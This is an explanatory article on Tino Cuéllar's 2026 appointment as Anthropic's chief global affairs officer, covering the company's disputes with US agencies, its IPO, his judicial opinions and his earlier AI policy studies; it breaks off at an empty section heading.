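# Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment as Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer

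## The appointment and the company that made it

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who goes by Tino, is an American legal scholar and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. On 4 August 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, named him its first chief global affairs officer, the executive who leads its policy work and its relations with governments in the United States and abroad. He had just left the presidency of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. At the time, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the department shut out a supplier, and the company was fighting the label in court. In June the Commerce Department had also barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two best models for 18 days.

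Anthropic announced that Cuéllar would lead its work on "policy, strategic international engagement, and government relationships worldwide". A company spokesperson told Reuters (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*) that Cuéllar reports to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and works from the San Francisco headquarters. He manages relations with the US government and with the many countries into which Anthropic is expanding.

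The post is therefore a headquarters job, one step below the president and above the staff who lobby in Washington. Until then, Amodei's brother Dario, the chief executive, had handled much of the contact at the highest level. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that he had gone to the White House to discuss the Mythos model. In June he met President Trump at the G7, and Trump said afterward that he no longer regarded the company as a threat (Constantin, 2026, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*).

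Cuéllar said in his statement that policymakers were realizing they stood at an "inflection point", where the choices made would decide whether humanity gained the benefits of AI or faced "enormous risk and growing inequality". He added that democracies "must set the terms on which this technology advances" and, in the same sentence, that no place was more consequential for shaping that work than Anthropic. The two claims are slightly awkward together, since Anthropic is a private company and one of the parties for which democracies would be setting terms.

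Amodei praised Cuéllar's "thoughtfulness, pragmatism, and deep commitment to the common good" and said she could think of nobody better prepared to work with governments, civil society and community groups. Neither she nor Cuéllar mentioned the Pentagon or the June order. Anthropic declined to make Cuéllar available to Reuters for an interview.

Cuéllar left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, where he had been a trustee since January, to take the job. The trustees select members of Anthropic's board and have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said the Trust would choose his successor by its normal process.

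### Anthropic and its models

Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Its backers include Amazon and Google. Its product is Claude, which NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* described as one of the most popular AI models on the market. Claude is a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own.

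The company has grown so fast that any figure more than a few months old is misleading. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) cites the company's securities filing, which shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $693 million. The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion, but about $72.4 billion of that reflects changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and other financing instruments, chiefly because the company's valuation had risen. By the end of September, more than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the preceding twelve months.

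Anthropic wrote in 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. Revenue may divide quite differently, but the figure suggests why the company wanted an executive to deal with governments around the world.

Franzen noted that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments from customers, with 80% coming from usage-based sales in the first half of 2026. The company's contracts for computing power, by contrast, can require it to pay for years, even for capacity it does not use. One equipment lease requires about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. A government order that cuts off customers can therefore reduce Anthropic's revenue quickly while it still owes these payments.

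The June order covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's top models. For relations with governments, the important difference between them is who can use them. The Fable line is on general sale. Mythos began in the spring of 2026 as a model that Anthropic held back from wide release and shared with partners, who used it to find and fix security holes in software, as Tom's Hardware reported.

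Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's "long-term benefit". This form lets directors turn down profitable business for the sake of the purpose, but it does not settle how much weight the purpose gets in any given decision. It also does not assure a government that the company's idea of what benefits humanity will match the government's.

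### Why governments take an interest

Claude's strongest versions are frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, and some of what they can do involves matters that governments have long dealt with. Hacking is the clearest example. A model that reads code well can find the flaws that let intruders into software. The software's maintainers can use that knowledge to fix the flaws, but an attacker can use it to break in first.

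In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had found security flaws in several major websites and operating systems (*Former Justice Cuellar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief*, Daily Journal, 2026). Officials will want to know who has access to a model that can do this and how well its maker guards it. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, cited a similar concern when he told the South China Morning Post that the June order was meant to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, 2026).

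Armed forces also want language models, which can sift intercepted messages much as they summarize contracts, so a maker's terms of use can limit what a military customer does. Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon held that it should be free to use the product for any lawful purpose, and then applied its supply-chain label to the company. Other governments that buy from Anthropic will also face the question of whether the supplier or the state sets the limits.

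AI's effect on jobs is a slower but broader worry. According to Franzen, Anthropic said in its securities filing that it aims to run millions of instances of Claude at once, working independently on assignments that last weeks, which it calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". If the plan works, it will change a great deal of office work, and elected officials will have to answer for the results. Axios observed in June that Democrats were already paying attention to growing populist discontent with AI. Anthropic also warned investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems, and that it remains unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization that deployed it.

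Anthropic disclosed that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent it an investigative demand in October 2026. The commission asked about consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. Such a demand is a request for information and does not establish wrongdoing.

### Reactions to the hire

An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the company had chosen Cuéllar as a consensus builder with wide government experience and expertise in AI. Dastin also noted the difficulty of his task, since Cuéllar had been a special assistant in Barack Obama's White House and now had to find common ground with a Republican administration that had blacklisted the company and then put controls on its models.

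Dastin also found a conservative who thought it could work. Oren Cass, founder of the think tank American Compass, called Cuéllar pragmatic and progressive, and predicted that he would be "open-minded" about the administration's positions and eager to find the root of any disagreement. The two have been friends for several years and have convened bipartisan lunch discussions together, so Cass has watched Cuéllar deal with people who disagree with him, but he is not a neutral judge. He also does not speak for the administration, and Dastin's report contains no comment from anyone who does, so it remains unclear whether officials would welcome Cuéllar's manner.

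Former colleagues praised him in similar terms. Tani Cantil-Sakauye, who was chief justice of California throughout Cuéllar's time on the court, told the Daily Journal that he was "a problem solver and a peace maker" who could "bring down the temperature in the room". But the judges on that court shared a legal method and a duty to decide the case, unlike a company and a government in litigation.

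Journalists differed on whether Anthropic's tensions with Trump were getting worse. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* described them as escalating, while the Reuters headline described them as persisting. Reuters seems closer to the truth. Trump told Axios in June that the company had "behaved very responsibly", and by August the government had lifted the export order after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, but the Pentagon's label was still in force and being disputed in court. In *Who is Tino Cuéllar, the ex-justice Anthropic trusts to coax the world*, a profile for a San Francisco news site, Brandon Pho (2026) focused instead on Cuéllar's role beyond Washington, presenting him as the company's global face, with the job of winning the world over to AI.

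Critics on both the left and the right have objected to the kind of hire Cuéllar represents, but published criticism of his appointment in particular is hard to find.

On the left, the watchdog group Revolving Door Project published a newsletter eight days after the announcement. In Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) the argument is that AI companies recruit former officials to win lax regulation and lucrative contracts, and that a future Democratic administration should not take these people back into senior posts. The group counted 14 former senior Biden officials at Anthropic, second only to OpenAI's 22. It did not name Cuéllar, and he fits the pattern loosely, since he came to the company from a think tank and a university. A critic of the same mind could make a more pointed objection. In 2025 Cuéllar co-led a study that informed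 SB 53, California's law on the safety practices of large AI developers, and a year later he went to work for one of those developers. (Anthropic had endorsed the bill, so he did not change sides on it.)

Criticism from the right of Anthropic's Democratic ties predates Cuéllar's appointment. The Information, citing two people familiar with the situation, reported in 2025 that Anthropic's hiring of several former Biden staffers had "aggravated" people in the Trump administration who worked on AI. The company then nearly hired a Republican as its head of government relations, but called off the hire and promoted an employee who had worked in the Obama administration. Around the same time, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* listed Democratic donors among the company's investors and former Biden aides among its leaders, and concluded that the company looked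 like "a Democratic insider network".

Given that history, appointing another Obama alumnus to the top policy job looks either stubborn or unconcerned. But Anthropic had made some moves in the other direction. In February 2026 it put Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, on its board, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026) reported. The new job is also worldwide, and most of the governments Cuéllar deals with have no stake in which American president he served.

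The company also had a financial reason to want settled relations. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) had announced a confidential draft filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, for a public share sale. Legaltech News' *Anthropic Hires Former CA Supreme Court Justice Tino Cuéllar* (2026) mentioned the possible listing in its report on the hire.

SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* had already said that the company's past trouble with the government "may come back to bite". Axios had written that some investors might discount the stock because of Anthropic's public benefit status, particularly if a dispute like the one with the Pentagon drew attention to that status again. The connection to Cuéllar's appointment is inferred from its timing. Anthropic did not mention the share sale when it announced the appointment.

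The sale went ahead on 19 November and broke the IPO record. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), passing the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June. The shares, priced at $83, closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If the disputes put buyers off, they were too few to spoil the debut. It is unclear how much calmer relations with Washington helped, let alone Cuéllar, who had been in the job for three months. A court had ruled for Anthropic in the meantime, and demand for AI shares was growing for other reasons.

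### Main dates, October 2025 to November 2026

- 14 October 2025: David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suits it.
- 21 January 2026: Cuéllar joins the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as Anthropic (2026) announces.
- Late February to March 2026: The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- March 2026: A federal judge in California blocks a wider ban covering government agencies, according to The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job*.
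- 8 April 2026: A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declines to pause the Pentagon's label, with a full hearing due on 19 May.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence; the order lasts 18 days.
- 4 August 2026: Anthropic names Cuéllar chief global affairs officer.
- 27 August 2026: The San Francisco court rules the Pentagon's label unlawful retaliation, a date given in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).
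- 29 September 2026: Dario Amodei and other AI executives meet Trump at the White House, as a photograph in Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*, records.
- 8 October 2026: Forlini reports Anthropic's plan to advise candidates of both parties on AI before the 2028 presidential election.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange.

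## Cuéllar's career in government, universities and the California Supreme Court

Cuéllar was born in Matamoros, Mexico, on 27 July 1972. He went to school on both sides of the border, for a time at a Catholic school in Brownsville, Texas, just across the Rio Grande. When he was 14, his family moved to Calexico, a border town in California. He graduated from the high school there, which Pho observes has few other powerful alumni.

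According to Stanford Law School's *Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar*, he earned a bachelor's degree at Harvard in 1993, followed by three graduate degrees whose studies overlapped: a master's in political science at Stanford in 1996, a law degree at Yale in 1997 and a doctorate in political science at Stanford in 2000. During law school he worked summers at the US Senate and for the president's Council of Economic Advisers. His first government job was at the Treasury, in Bill Clinton's second term.

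He also clerked for Mary Schroeder, chief judge of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. (His wife, Lucy Koh, is now a judge on the same court. Appeals in Anthropic's San Francisco case against the Pentagon go there, and federal law disqualifies a judge whose spouse is an officer of a party, so she would have to step aside.)

Cuéllar joined the Stanford law faculty in 2001. His main subject was administrative law, the rules for how government agencies make and enforce decisions, and he also wrote on public health, immigration and international security. Expertise in administrative law is probably more useful to Anthropic than expertise in diplomacy, because the company's disputes with Washington have mostly been about what an agency may do under a particular statute.

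### Obama's White House and Stanford's institutes

After the 2008 election, Cuéllar helped run the Obama transition's working group on immigration. He then took leave from Stanford to serve in 2009 and 2010 as special assistant to the president for justice and regulatory policy. In that post, he led the White House Domestic Policy Council's teams on civil and criminal justice, public health, immigration and regulatory reform.

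Cuéllar helped negotiate several bipartisan laws. The Fair Sentencing Act narrowed the gap between penalties for crack and powder cocaine. The Food Safety Modernization Act gave the Food and Drug Administration more power to prevent contamination and order recalls, and the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act gave the same agency authority over tobacco products. He also worked on the repeal of "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that barred openly gay people from the military.

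This part of his career bears most directly on the new job. Two of the laws gave a federal agency more control over an industry's products, so he knows from experience how a White House weighs a company's objections to regulation. But it is hard to tell how much he influenced the result, since many officials work on any large bill. He was also negotiating for the majority, as Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress.

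His next assignment is better evidence that he can build consensus, as Anthropic says. In 2011 Arne Duncan, the education secretary, made him co-chair of a national commission on inequality in schools. Its 27 members issued a unanimous report in February 2013, with recommendations on school finance, teaching and early childhood education. Groups that large rarely agree unanimously, although a commission that only makes recommendations can agree more easily than legislators who must fund them.

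Back at Stanford, he became co-director of the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) in 2011, alongside Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. In 2013 he took over CISAC's parent body, the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, where he expanded research on nuclear security and started a university-wide cybersecurity program. He also kept up his interest in immigration, warning in a CISAC interview, *Cuéllar outlines complexities of border security and immigration policy*, that a bad law could keep millions of prospective immigrants from gaining full legal status.

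### The California Supreme Court and a governor's power

Cuéllar was not interested in becoming a judge when his name first came up for the California Supreme Court in 2011. Governor Jerry Brown nominated him three years later. A state commission confirmed him unanimously, voters approved him for a full term in November 2014, and he took his seat in January 2015, according to Justia's *Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar*. He was the first Mexican immigrant to serve on the court, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar*. During his nearly seven years as a justice, he continued teaching at Stanford and led the state courts' effort to serve the millions of Californians who speak limited English.

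In *United Auburn Indian Community of the Auburn Rancheria v. Newsom*, one of his best-known opinions, Cuéllar (2020) considered whether California's governor could act for the state in approving a casino that federal officials wanted to allow. Under federal law, the secretary of the interior may permit casino-style gambling on land that the government has newly taken into trust for a tribe, but usually only if the state's governor concurs. The Enterprise Rancheria tribe asked for a site in Yuba County in 2002, and Governor Brown concurred in 2012.

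The United Auburn Indian Community, which owned a casino about 20 miles from the site, sued. It pointed out that the state constitution lets the governor negotiate compacts, which are gambling agreements with tribes, but does not mention a power to concur in a federal decision.

Cuéllar began by rejecting the governor's broadest argument, finding that it read too much into Proposition 1A, the constitutional amendment California voters passed in 2000 to allow tribal casinos "in accordance with federal law". The governor had argued that this phrase gave him whatever powers federal gambling law expects governors to have.

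He reached the same result on narrower grounds. He reasoned that Proposition 1A had lifted California's casino ban for all tribal land, including land newly taken into trust, so a governor who concurred was acting in line with state policy. Governors had also long given or refused consent under other federal statutes, on matters such as estuary plans and the cleanup of a former army base, in most cases without a state law that expressly allowed it. Finally, a state statute makes the governor the "sole official organ of communication" between California and the federal government.

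Cuéllar concluded that the governor could concur because the legislature had not forbidden it. He placed the case in a "zone of twilight" between the two branches, a phrase from a US Supreme Court justice's 1952 opinion on the limits of presidential power. He added that the legislature could restrict or abolish the governor's power to concur at any time. He rejected the complaint that he was giving one official too much control, writing that nothing in the opinion "anoints the Governor Emperor of tribal gaming", because a casino still needed the consent of the tribe, a compact and the secretary's approval. Interior secretaries had asked governors to concur only 16 times nationwide in 31 years, and governors had agreed ten times.

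The court split 5–2, according to *Divided court allows Governor to authorize casino gambling on off-reservation Indian lands* (2020), a post on At the Lectern, a law firm's blog about the court. Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye, who later praised Cuéllar as a peacemaker, wrote in dissent that voters had "endorsed gaming compacts, and only compacts", and that an average voter would not have found such a consequential power in the text.

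Her objection is serious. Cuéllar conceded that the ballot materials arguably suggested a narrower main purpose, to allow gambling on land where no concurrence was needed.

A lower court soon found a limit to the ruling. Voters had rejected the compact for another proposed site, in Madera County, in 2014, and the California Court of Appeal (2021) held that their vote also annulled the governor's concurrence. The California Court of Appeal (2025) restated that holding in a rival tribe's later suit.

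In the opinion, Cuéllar interprets executive power fairly broadly. Where the law is silent, he lets the executive act and leaves it to the legislature to object. This is some evidence that he does not distrust strong executives on principle, though approving a casino that a tribe has asked for is very different from blacklisting a supplier.

### Arrest, DNA and bail

Cuéllar was much less deferential to the state when it demanded something from a person in custody. In January 2009, a San Francisco police officer saw Mark Buza running from a patrol car whose tires were on fire. Police found matches in his pocket and took him to jail, where he refused to swab his cheek for a DNA sample. Proposition 69, which voters passed in 2004, requires every adult arrested for a felony to give one. A jury convicted Buza of arson and of refusing to provide the sample.

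In *People v. Buza* (2018), the California Supreme Court upheld the second conviction by a 4–3 vote. The majority followed *Maryland v. King*, a 2013 US Supreme Court decision that treated the DNA swab as a routine booking step comparable to fingerprinting. Daily Journal's *State high court narrowly upholds DNA collection for felony arrests* (2018) noted that the ruling left people arrested in other circumstances free to raise privacy objections.

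Cuéllar's dissent starts from the state constitution, which, unlike the federal one, lists privacy among people's inalienable rights. Californians added the word in 1972, and Cuéllar quoted that year's ballot argument, which warned that computerized records would allow "cradle-to-grave" profiles of every American. He thought the majority had a duty to interpret California's constitution independently, but had instead looked for a good reason to depart from the federal ruling.

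He then compared the government's reasons with its own practice. The state said it needed DNA to confirm an arrestee's identity and make bail decisions. But a DNA profile took about 30 days to produce, compared with about 27 minutes for a fingerprint search, and many arrestees had left custody by the time the profile was ready.

The remaining justification was that the searches might help solve other crimes. Cuéllar accepted this as a legitimate aim, and the state could cite more than 31,000 matches between arrestees and unsolved cases. But he objected that police ordinarily need some reason to suspect a particular person before they search for evidence against him. Nearly all police work aims to solve crimes, so if that aim alone could justify a search, he argued, it would justify almost any search.

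The part of the dissent most interesting for his present job is about stored data. The law had real safeguards. The laboratory built its profiles from stretches of DNA with no known link to any trait or disease, and anyone who knowingly misused a sample could go to prison for up to three years. Cuéllar thought this was not enough, because the sample itself still held the person's entire genetic code, and he considered it an intrusion for the government to keep that information, whatever it did with it. People who were never convicted had to apply to have their records erased.

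He also pointed to a less intrusive way to get most of the same benefit. The legislature had already approved a fallback version of the law that would take effect if the courts struck down the existing one. Under it, jails would hold each sample until a judge or grand jury had found grounds for the case, and the state would automatically delete the records of people it did not convict. He estimated that waiting for a judge would add at most 48 hours to a process that already took a month.

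Buza's case was an awkward one for this argument, because the police had good grounds to arrest him and he admitted at trial that he had set the fire. The majority therefore limited its ruling to people in his position. Cuéllar replied that nobody had proved anything on the day of the swab, so the law had to treat Buza like an arrestee who would later turn out to be innocent.

This dissent is probably the closest Cuéllar came as a judge to the related question raised by Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. It concerns police and a state constitution, so it does not show what he thinks the law requires of the military. But he clearly did not think rules against misuse fully resolve the concerns about bulk collection.

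In 2021 he returned to the treatment of people who have been arrested but not convicted, this time writing for a unanimous court. In *In re Humphrey*, Cuéllar held that the constitution forbids judges from keeping someone in jail before trial only because that person cannot afford bail. Setting bail that a defendant cannot possibly pay has the same effect as ordering detention, but without the findings that would justify it. Judges therefore have to consider what a defendant can pay and whether some other condition, such as supervision, would protect the public and bring the defendant back to court.

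### A drug maker's duty to warn

In *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017), the California Supreme Court considered whether a company could be liable for harm from a drug it had not made. In 2007 a pregnant woman took terbutaline to stop premature labor. Her twins were later diagnosed with autism, and the family alleged that the drug had damaged the twins' developing brains and that its label should have warned of the risk. Terbutaline was the generic version of Brethine, an asthma drug Novartis had made until December 2001. Novartis argued that it owed the family nothing because it had not made the pills and had sold the rights to Brethine almost six years earlier.

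Cuéllar, writing for the majority, based his answer on the federal rules for drug labels. A brand-name manufacturer may strengthen a warning on its own initiative, but a generic manufacturer must copy the brand-name label exactly. For that reason, federal law bars patients from suing a generic manufacturer over an inadequate warning. Because the brand-name manufacturer controls the warning for both products, Cuéllar concluded that it owes a duty of care to patients who take either one. He also concluded that a manufacturer that sells the rights to the drug may still be liable if its failure to update the label foreseeably caused the injury.

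According to Mondaq's account of the case, the court also made the practical argument that a brand-name company has less reason to keep its label up to date once the patent expires and generic competitors take over sales. The prospect of being sued gives the company a reason to keep updating it.

The ruling only allowed the family to revise its complaint and continue. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true, so the California Supreme Court did not find that terbutaline had caused the twins' autism or that Novartis had been careless.

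Business groups disliked the theory, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had filed a brief urging the court to keep to established principles of product liability. One objection is that the ruling makes one company the insurer of a whole market, including products from which it earns nothing. The court answered that generic manufacturers remained liable for their own failures, such as manufacturing defects or a label that did not match the brand-name drug's.

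The vote was again 4–3, with the permanent justices evenly split. The majority included a temporary justice, chosen at random to fill a vacant seat, and At the Lectern's *4-3 drug liability opinion might be a rehearing candidate* (2017) suggested that the court might reconsider the case for that reason.

Drug labels are subject to unusual federal rules, so the holding does not carry over to AI models. The reasoning might still worry an AI developer. Cuéllar's opinion places responsibility on the firm that controls the safety information, even when someone else sells the product, and many companies build products on Claude.

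Cuéllar ruled for industry in some cases and against it in others. In 2019 he wrote the opinion that barred local businesses from suing in negligence for purely financial losses after the Aliso Canyon gas leak, because he saw no workable way to limit such claims. In a 2018 case involving the lender CashCall, he held that the interest rate on a consumer loan can be high enough to make the loan unlawful.

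### The Carnegie Endowment

Cuéllar left the court in the autumn of 2021 to run the Carnegie Endowment. He was its president from November 2021 to June 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar*, and remains a distinguished fellow there. He took over from William Burns, who had left to direct the CIA, and was succeeded by Avril Haines, who had been director of national intelligence under President Biden.

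Under Cuéllar, Carnegie opened new centers abroad, made its finances more independent and started programs on the energy transition and the global order, according to Stanford Law School. It also expanded its research on AI, which he was by then writing about and advising governments on himself. He co-chaired a bipartisan Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and American Security. Proliferation has some relevance to Anthropic, since nuclear policy has always had to deal with technology that has both civilian and military uses.

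The Carnegie presidency seems the most similar of his earlier posts to the one at Anthropic. Both jobs involve dealing with many governments on behalf of an organization that has no authority over them. The main difference is that Carnegie gives officials advice they can ignore with little consequence, while Anthropic sells them a product and asks them for favorable rules. A foreign minister who was glad to hear from him as president of a think tank may be more guarded when he represents a supplier.

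During the Biden years he also sat on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, which gives the president an outside view of how well the intelligence agencies are working, and the Foreign Affairs Policy Board, which advises the State Department. These seats brought him close to the national security officials Anthropic most needs to get along with, though under a different administration, and all three presidents he has served were Democrats.

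Nothing in this record shows that Cuéllar had run a company's lobbying or held an executive job in business before August 2026. He does have plenty of experience as a director. He chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, a large charitable funder, from 2021 to 2026, and joined Harvard's governing board in 2019. A Stanford Law School biography that predates his move to Anthropic also lists him on the boards of Inflection AI, a commercial AI company, and LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. But directors supervise a company's managers and do not usually lobby officials themselves, so Cuéllar will have to rely on the lobbyists who now report to him for their experience of that work.

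## Cuéllar's work on AI policy before he joined the company

While still a judge, Cuéllar helped write a study of how the US government was using AI. Five years later, as president of Carnegie, he helped lead a study for California's governor on how to regulate the companies that make AI. In both, he faced the difficulty that officials have to answer for systems they understand less well than the people who built them do.

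### Government by Algorithm

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, commissioned the first study, *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020). Cuéllar was one of its four lead authors. They observed that many scholars had speculated about how government should regulate AI, but little was known about how government itself used it. At the time, Cuéllar also chaired the board of AI Now, an institute that studies AI's effects on society.

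The team surveyed 142 federal departments and agencies. It left out 21 military and intelligence organizations, according to Bloomberg Law, and agencies with fewer than 400 employees, according to VentureBeat. The team interviewed federal officials and had help from 35 law, computer science and engineering students, most of them at Stanford, according to Stanford Law School. Computer scientists then rated how advanced each tool was.

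They found that 45% of the agencies had experimented with AI, though this figure does not measure how much the agencies relied on it. The Social Security Administration had a system for catching errors in its benefits decisions, and the Postal Service had a project on self-driving mail vehicles. The computer scientists rated only 12% of the uses as highly sophisticated, but many of the uses had too few public details for a clear judgment.

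Cuéllar co-wrote a chapter on law enforcement at Customs and Border Protection, one of the agencies using facial recognition, and another on how two agencies deal with the public.

Engstrom and colleagues' main legal concern was that agencies might be unable to explain their decisions. The law generally requires officials to give reasons when they deny someone a benefit, but many of the more advanced AI tools reach their results in ways nobody can fully explain. The authors expected administrative law to constrain agencies' use of AI more than the Constitution would. The relevant doctrines they describe include due process and arbitrary-and-capricious review, under which a court can strike down an agency decision that is not properly reasoned.

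Their most practical proposal was that an agency continually check the software by having people decide a random sample of cases without it. If the software went wrong, or if staff began accepting its answers without thinking, decisions in the other cases would start to differ from those in the sample.

The authors did not want every agency to publish its code. Openness might suit a welfare program, but if a regulator reveals how it picks targets for investigation, the targets can learn to avoid being chosen. Large firms could also employ computer scientists to work out the method, leaving smaller businesses to bear more of the enforcement. The authors declined to take a general position on whether government should use AI, and asked for concrete thinking instead of "facile calls for prohibition" or "blind faith in innovation".

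Agency staff had built 53% of the tools that the team profiled, and the team concluded that government needed its own technical experts. That September, *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government*, a policy brief by Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020), made the point more bluntly, crediting many of the most compelling tools to "public-spirited technologists – not profit-driven private contractors". The recommendation is awkward for Cuéllar, who now works for a private contractor. It predates the current generation of models, which no ordinary agency could build for itself, but an agency still needs people who can judge what it is buying.

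### A working group after a veto

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener on the most powerful AI models. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill would have required developers of these models to run safety tests, submit to annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

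That same month Newsom asked Cuéllar, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and Jennifer Chayes, who heads UC Berkeley's college of computing, to help the state find its own approach. The Governor of California (2025) described the aim as "workable guardrails" based on an empirical, scientific analysis of frontier models' capabilities and risks. The request also let Newsom reject one bill without rejecting regulation altogether.

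The three co-leads and 20 other scholars, most of them at Stanford, published a draft in March 2025. They invited public comments, received more than 60, and published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. They took no side on any particular bill, and they left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental impact of data centers because they read the governor's request as being about frontier models.

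The working group started from a dilemma described in an international report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Lawmakers who act on thin evidence may impose useless rules, but waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The group favored rules that produce evidence, chiefly by making companies reveal what they know. Under this approach, which the group called "trust but verify", the state would rely on developers' expertise about their own models but give outsiders the means to check what developers said.

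### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

Cuéllar and his colleagues argued that lawmakers can use evidence of harms that have not happened yet. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. For AI, they drew on tests, simulations and the history of other industries.

Tobacco was their main example of hidden evidence. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. In 1966, after the companies had lobbied against anything stronger, federal law required only a mild, one-line warning on cigarette packs. Weaker federal rules also overrode states that wanted to go further. The companies settled with the states in 1998, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

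The oil industry was a similar case. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The working group thought that independent assessors could have told policymakers what the companies knew much sooner.

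The internet was an example of the harm delay can do. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student who wanted to count the machines on the network released a program that compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The basic security flaws remained even after that, and by the time the network became commercial it was too late to design them out.

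The group also gave examples of regulation that worked. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968 over the auto industry's objections. The belts did not make cars any less useful for carrying people.

These histories show what can go wrong better than they show how likely it is. Tobacco and oil companies are notorious because they hid what they knew, so their cases are weak evidence of how often companies with private knowledge of a risk do the same.

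The group cited more direct evidence about AI companies themselves, a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on openness using reports they had submitted. The developers averaged 34% for openness about their training data, 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects in the world.

The group relied heavily on the companies' own documents for its account of the risks. Anthropic, for instance, had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. The companies had published such findings voluntarily, which is some reason to trust the findings, but the state was still learning about the danger from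 the firms it was thinking of regulating.

### What the working group recommended

The group wanted developers to disclose more about where they get training data, how they manage safety risks, how they protect their models from theft, how they test a model before release, and how people use it afterward. In most cases it preferred publication to confidential reports, because journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm.

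The group then argued that disclosure would not be enough, because developers do not fully understand their own models and outside testers would find more flaws. But many companies' terms of service forbid the probing that safety research requires, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks a ban or even a lawsuit. The group supported a safe harbor, which would give good-faith researchers legal protection like that of outside cybersecurity testers.

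On whistleblower protections, the group mostly described options for lawmakers. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to protect contractors as well as employees. They might also protect people who report dangers that break no law, since a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without doing anything illegal.

The proposal for incident reports borrowed from aviation and medicine, where regulators collect accounts of accidents and side effects and look for patterns. Developers would have to report serious incidents, and users could do so voluntarily. The group advised the state to start with a narrow definition of a reportable incident and widen it as it gained experience, because too many trivial reports would bury the important ones. The group admitted that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory.

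The group also considered which companies to regulate. A rule might apply above a certain number of employees, amount of computing power, score on a test of dangerous abilities, or number of users. The group advised against relying on the usual measures of company size, pointing out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was small but influential. It also advised against relying on computing power alone, which is easy to measure before training begins but is a poor guide to risk because newer methods get more ability out of less computing. The group suggested using computing power at most as a first filter, and said the state should be able to change both the threshold and what it measures.

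### Objections to the draft

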